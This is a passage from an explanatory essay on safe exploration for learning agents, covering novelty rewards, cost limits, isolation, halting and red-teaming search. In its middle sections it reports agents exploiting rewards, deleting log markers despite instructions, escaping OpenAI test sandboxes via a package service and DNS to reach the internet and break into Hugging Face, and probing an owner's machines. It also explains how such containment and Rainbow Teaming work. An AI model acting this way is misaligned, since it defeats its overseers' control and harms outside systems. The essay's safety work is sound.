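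*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared different amounts of curiosity reward in a model that writes summaries. Applying the reward to all of the text instead of about 20% barely changed the variety of the summaries but lowered their alignment score from 0.95 to 0.88. The score comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Too much curiosity reward can therefore make the output worse, though not necessarily dangerous.

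TerraLingua compared agents with and without an instruction to be creative. The creative populations went extinct early, but this result shows how well the agents themselves survived, not whether they harmed anyone else.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a suitable test in 2020, in which an agent must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Running this test with several strengths of novelty reward, including zero, and counting the crashes would measure the risk directly.

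### The case for novelty pressure

An agent without novelty pressure can still be unsafe. Stagnant agents waste money, and some break down in harmful ways, like the vending agent that sent its supplier increasingly extreme legal threats. Limits on steps and spending can stop most such runs without making the agent try anything new, which is a good reason to set the limits first. But stopping a run doesn't finish the work, so an operator who needs the agent to recover still has to let it try something else.

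Novelty pressure may also make an agent less likely to keep pursuing one flawed objective. In Boat Race, another of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles as it goes round a track. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward was about 22 and their hidden reward stayed near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The models were both stuck in a loop and exploiting the reward, and they never tried the better behaviour. *SAGE* (2025) dealt with a similar problem in agents that rewrite search queries. The agents kept copying the original query, so the method penalised exact copies and prompted the agents to try alternatives.

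However, a novelty reward is itself an imperfect objective, whether it replaces the original or is added to it. An agent could escape SAGE's penalty by changing a single word. A novelty bonus also fades with repetition while an exploit keeps earning points, so the agent may explore for a while and then return to the exploit. In Absent Supervisor, the exploration prompt only delayed the unsafe route. In MAP-Elites, a design that earns a false high score takes over its cell and stays there until another design scores higher.

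The best argument for novelty is that a varied search can expose faults before release. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses novelty search and quality diversity to look for many different situations in which a trained agent fails. Novelty search is useful here because a test often yields only success or failure, which gives an ordinary search no intermediate scores to improve. Exploits can also expose faults. The braking program that overflowed its simulator led to early work on using evolution to find software bugs, and Lehman and colleagues describe such cases as "unintended debugging".

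This benefit depends on someone examining what the search finds and on running it in a sandbox, because finding a new way to crash a live system means crashing it. A search in a simulator can miss faults that appear only in the real world, and failing to find a fault doesn't prove that there are none. If the agent keeps learning, the results apply only to the version tested, so the operator has to repeat the search as the agent changes.

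## Limiting exploration without ending it

An operator can let an agent keep trying new things while limiting where it tries them and how much damage a failure can do. Ecoffet and colleagues thought it might be impossible to predict the results of an open-ended search from its starting conditions. Limiting what the agent can do at each step makes such predictions less important.

The evidence for these limits is uneven. Researchers have tested cost limits, and cautious policies that take over when an agent nears them, on simulated tasks and a few real robots. OpenAI uses isolation, rapid halting and repeated tests, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes. Full restoration points and minimum standards for novelty are mostly proposals for language-model agents.

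### Deciding what may vary

The operator should start by sorting the agent's actions into those it can take freely, those that need approval and those it can never take. A vending agent could change its product range freely and its prices within a set band. It might need approval to sign up a new supplier or place an unusually large order. It should never be able to change its spending limit, its safety tests or the sales log.

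Permissions should enforce the last group, because an instruction may not be enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent removed the log markers despite an instruction to leave them alone.

OpenAI employees who use the coding agent Codex normally have to run Auto-Review, which assesses actions that need approval and refers risky ones back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* from November 2026.

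### Exploring in an isolated copy

An agent should first try new behaviour in a copy of itself that can't reach customers, money or live systems. For a vending agent, the copy could have the same software and memory, but simulated customers and a mail server that delivers nothing.

OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can use, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, and monitors track everything frontier research models do.

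Two incidents in 2026 led OpenAI to strengthen this system. In July, models in a cybersecurity test wrote files to an internal software package service to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They also reached the internet through this service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research agent exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

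In both cases, the way out was an ordinary service that the environment needed to function. An operator should therefore check everything an isolated copy shares with the outside, especially anything it can write to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its isolation is impossible to breach. The same outlet reports that California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments.

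OpenAI moves a model from isolated research to employee use once it passes a safety review, and releases it to the public after another review. The models employees use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment training, filters and monitoring at that stage. A smaller operator can also expand gradually, for example by trying a new pricing plan on one vending machine before using it on all twenty.

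### Capping time, money and irreversible actions

Hard caps limit the damage when the earlier measures fail. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives an agent a fixed number of tool calls and output tokens and counts both down as it works. Only successful calls count against the tool-call limit, so an agent that kept repeating a failing call would use up only its tokens. A cap for a long-running agent should count failed calls too.

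*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) assigns each tool a price and sets a hard limit on total spending. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) instead reduces the final reward as the agent uses more resources to explore, so the agent has to decide whether another test is worth the lost reward. This discourages waste but doesn't guarantee that the run will end, so it works best combined with a hard limit.

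The operator also needs a way to stop a run early. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the machines that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, the models stop as well.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In the September incident, monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, a faster shutdown mechanism would have saved little time. OpenAI now pauses a job automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

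Agents can still do a lot in the 35 seconds before a halt takes full effect. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each made one tool call every ten seconds, they would make 35,000 more calls in that time. Irreversible actions therefore need a separate limit, set in advance. The operator can require approval for each one, or hold outgoing emails and payments for an hour to leave time to cancel them.

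### Reward, novelty and a limit on cost

Some harm is minor and repeatable, such as wasted stock or a scratched robot, and an agent that could never risk any would learn very little. Constrained reinforcement learning allows a limited amount. The agent maximises its reward plus a novelty bonus while its expected cost stays below a limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + βnₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

At step t, rₜ is the reward, nₜ the novelty and cₜ the cost. β sets how much novelty counts, d is the limit, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. E is the average over many runs.

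A common way to solve this is to turn the limit into a penalty with weight λ, so that each action scores

r + βn − λc

Suppose a new action has a reward of 1, novelty of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, and λ is 2. A familiar action with no novelty and no cost scores 0.9. The new action scores:

- With β = 0.5: 1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so the agent picks the familiar action.
- With β = 1: 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so the agent picks the new one.

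The new action is equally dangerous in both cases, but the agent chooses it once the novelty weight β exceeds 0.625. A large enough β can outweigh any fixed penalty, so an operator who raises β to get a stuck agent moving may weaken the effect of the safety penalty without changing the penalty.

A constrained learner adjusts λ during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit. With β = 1, the new action no longer scores highest once λ passes 3. The novelty bonus should also fade as the agent learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can pull the agent away from the best solution.

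The larger problem is that the limit applies to average cost. Suppose the limit, d, is 0.5, and an action has a cost of 0 in 999 runs out of 1,000 but 400 in the remaining one. Its average cost is 0.4, so it is allowed. *Physical AI* (2026) also notes that a budget for expected cost does not guarantee safety on any individual run. Catastrophic actions need a ban or human approval, whatever their average cost.

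Another option is to give each run its own budget. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tracks how much of the budget remains and removes unsafe actions at each step. This can enforce the limit when actions have predictable results. Otherwise, enforcement depends on how well the agent estimates the budget an action might use.

### What the limit costs

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tested SOOPER, a method that starts with a cautious policy known to be safe. Before each real action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent can take an action with an estimated future cost of 3, but if the estimate is 5, the total of 11 is over the limit and the cautious policy acts instead.

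The agent tries riskier behaviour in a learned model of its environment. Where the model is uncertain, the agent earns a novelty bonus in simulation, but the same uncertainty raises the estimated risk of acting in the real world. Both effects shrink as the agent collects data.

SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks in the main comparison, and matched or beat every other method that also stayed within it. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repeats, the car kept to the limit and ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. This shows that a limited agent can still improve a lot, but it doesn't show how much more reward an unlimited one would have earned.

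*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains why agents often break their limits during training. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower estimate will be 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, an average of 9. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate therefore tends to pick actions whose danger it has underestimated.

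The MICE method stores dangerous situations the agent has been in and adds an extra cost to similar ones, which pushes the agent away from them.

| Test | Performance | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOOPER on the real car | About twice the cautious policy's reward | Stayed within the cost limit |
| MICE on a simulated runner with a speed limit | Lower than a rival called PID Lagrangian | None, while the rival exceeded the cost limit |
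| MICE on navigation tasks | Similar to its rivals or better | Fewer than its rivals |
| MICE with a fixed extra cost instead of its memory | Lower than with the memory | More with an extra cost of 5 than with 3 |

On the running task, breaking the limit brought more reward, so keeping to it reduced performance somewhat. In some of the navigation tasks, MICE was safer and also performed better, perhaps because avoiding hazards helped it reach the goal.

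The last row is a reason not to simply raise the penalty. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) proposes a penalty that increases progressively, because learning is often unstable close to the limit.

An agent using MICE normally has to enter dangerous situations before it can store them in memory. Where that would be unacceptable, as with self-driving cars, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data. An operator could use old incident reports in the same way.

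### A minimum standard before novelty counts

The minimum standard that Lehman and Stanley suggest for novelty could be a limit on cost. Suppose that only actions costing at most 0.2 can earn a novelty bonus in the earlier example. The new action costs 0.3, so it gets no bonus and scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It now loses to the familiar action no matter how large β is.

However, the standard limits only the novelty bonus. If the new action had a reward of 2, it would score 1.4 and win without any bonus, so the operator still needs the caps.

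SOOPER similarly ends a simulated trial as soon as an action would trigger the cautious policy, and gives the agent credit only for what that policy would probably earn from there. Going further past the limit earns the agent no additional novelty bonus.

A standard that is too strict can also cause stagnation. In the deceptive maze, for example, a rule that counted novelty only near the goal would have removed the robots on the right route. It is safer to require that a new behaviour is valid and within the agent's resource limits and permissions, and to have an external evaluator check this.

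### Testing again after every lasting change

A lasting change is anything the next session inherits, such as a new note in memory, an update to the weights or an edit to the scaffold. Sheth and colleagues point out that the guidance given to an evolving system can go out of date along with its tests, so the operator should review both together.

Past failures are good tests of new safeguards. When OpenAI redeployed a long-running model internally, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging into its owner's other live machines to look around. However, the replay covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

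The tests also need enough trials to catch rare failures. If a change makes the agent do something dangerous in 1% of cases, 100 independent trials will miss it about 37% of the time, and 300 trials about 5% of the time. Running the full set after every memory edit would be slow, so an operator could run a short set after each one and the full set after any change to the weights or scaffold, or after a fixed number of edits. The details of each test should vary, because Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to recognise a test that always used the same inputs.

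OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, but OpenAI says it is still working towards this. Its stricter evidence requirements have already led it to hold back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

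### Using novelty to find faults

Novelty pressure can also improve the tests themselves. An ordinary search for prompts that make a model misbehave may find one weakness and return many versions of it. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, uses MAP-Elites to look for a variety of weaknesses instead.

The grid's features might be the kind of harm a prompt could cause and the style of persuasion it uses. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit another cell, and the program tries the new prompt on the model under test. A judge, usually another language model, compares the response with the one the cell's current prompt produced, and the program keeps the more effective prompt in the cell. Empty cells show where the search has found nothing yet.

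Sheth and colleagues cite Rainbow Teaming and two successors as work that makes models more robust by training them on the resulting prompts and then searching again. The tester should keep some prompts out of training, since a model can learn to refuse the exact prompts it has seen and still fail on similar ones.

The same approach could work for a long-running agent, with situations in place of prompts. One side of the grid might list the agent's tools and the other the kinds of trouble it could meet, such as a late delivery, a misleading error message or a request from someone without authority. Each cell would hold the situation that led to the worst behaviour, and the grid could serve as the test set after the next lasting change.

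The search should run in the isolated copy. Like any quality-diversity search, it covers only the kinds of failure the tester included in the grid, and a poor judge can fill a cell with a harmless response.

### Keeping versions that can be restored

If a test fails, the operator needs an earlier version to return to. Each saved version should include the weights, memory, scaffold, tools and permissions, because an old model reading new notes is a combination nobody has tested, and the notes may have caused the failure. The operator should practise restoring a version before an emergency and run the current safety tests on it, since an older version may have faults that nobody knew to look for when it was saved.

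Restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. A restored vending agent, for example, would find a warehouse full of stock that it has no record of ordering. The operator should therefore keep a separate log of outside actions and give it to the restored agent. SOOPER avoids part of this problem by switching to its cautious policy while that policy can still keep the agent within the limit.

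SOOPER's car also returned to a starting position after each attempt. Most long-running agents work in a single continuous run without resets, and Wendl and colleagues list learning under those conditions as an open problem.
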